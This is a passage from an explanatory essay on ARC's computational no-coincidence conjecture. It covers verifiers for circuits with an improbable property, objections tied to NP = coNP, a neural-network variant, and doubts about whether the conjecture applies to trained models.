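The verifier may therefore accept some circuits that lack property P. Suppose a circuit for n = 20 leaves the first 20 bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other 40. Only the middle 20 bits of the input matter, so there are about a million cases, each with about a one in a million chance of violating P. The chance that the circuit has P rises to about 37 per cent. The verifier has to accept every such circuit that has P, and ARC thinks that pointing out the untouched bits should be enough for the verifier to accept them. Like one of Pollock's defeaters, this fact puts the circuit in a narrower class where the old probability no longer applies.

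There need not be a reason why a group is an exception to agreement. The counting argument itself implies that there will be vast numbers of exceptions, and they may have nothing else in common.

We would look for a cause if an exception were extreme enough, such as all 200 boyfriends of Marthas having an accident. Only about 1 in 10^232 subsets of that size consists entirely of drivers who have an accident. But Pollock's argument doesn't guarantee that we would find a cause. Agreement gives us a reason to expect a typical value, but it doesn't explain why some cases are not typical.

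### Doubts about the conjecture

If the verifier could never accept a circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means, roughly, that whenever a certain kind of search has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false. In the online discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's researchers agree, and report that many theoretical computer scientists think the no-coincidence conjecture is false too. They reply that 99 per cent is a much weaker requirement than 100 per cent, because the verifier only has to detect that a circuit does not look random in a way that could produce the property. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* adds that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself, so the exact percentage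 may not matter much.

A commenter objects that some mathematical truths have only astronomically long proofs, and that others may be true for no reason. ARC's researchers answer the first point by saying that a reason can be a heuristic argument, like the one about the untouched bits, and need not be a proof.

On the second point, they accept that many things happen by chance and say we have to allow for the number of possibilities. If ten bits can describe each of 1,024 possibilities, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true and none needs explaining. Property P is different because it is so improbable that the number of possible circuits cannot make up for it. The commenter was not persuaded, and expects most truths about simple programs to have no explanation shorter than running them.

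The evidence so far comes from small cases. When ARC's researchers randomly generated small circuits with property P, the structure responsible was immediately obvious, but the question remains open for large circuits. ARC also proved a similar principle about the number of triangles in random graphs, but considers that setting too simple to be informative. It suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because there may be no way to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

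Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version for neural networks and take no position on whether it is true. Their networks use tanh and have random weights, n inputs and n outputs. The property in question is that none of the 2^n inputs made up of 1's and −1's gives an output that is negative in every place. This property is too common for the conjecture as stated. Each input has a 1 in 2^n chance of giving such an output, so on average exactly one input does. If the outputs behave independently, about 37 per cent of networks have no such input, and no verifier could accept all of those networks and still reject 99 per cent of random ones. Requiring only half of the places to be negative would repair the conjecture, because we would then expect 2^(n/2) such inputs and it would be surprising to find none.

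Even a correct conjecture about random circuits might not carry over to trained models. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a researcher who worked at ARC until January 2025, argues that some of what a network does has no real explanation. For example, a network learns that "Obama" usually follows "Barack", which is just a fact about its training text. A 2026 reply from ARC accepts that an estimator must learn such facts from data, but holds that everything the network computes from them should be explicable. A chess program's chance of winning after losing its queen would be one example, because it depends only on the rules and the two programs playing.

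The conjecture also guarantees only that suitable advice exists, not that anyone can find it. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director assesses these separately. He considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that finding them for neural networks is practical, meaning not much harder than training the network.
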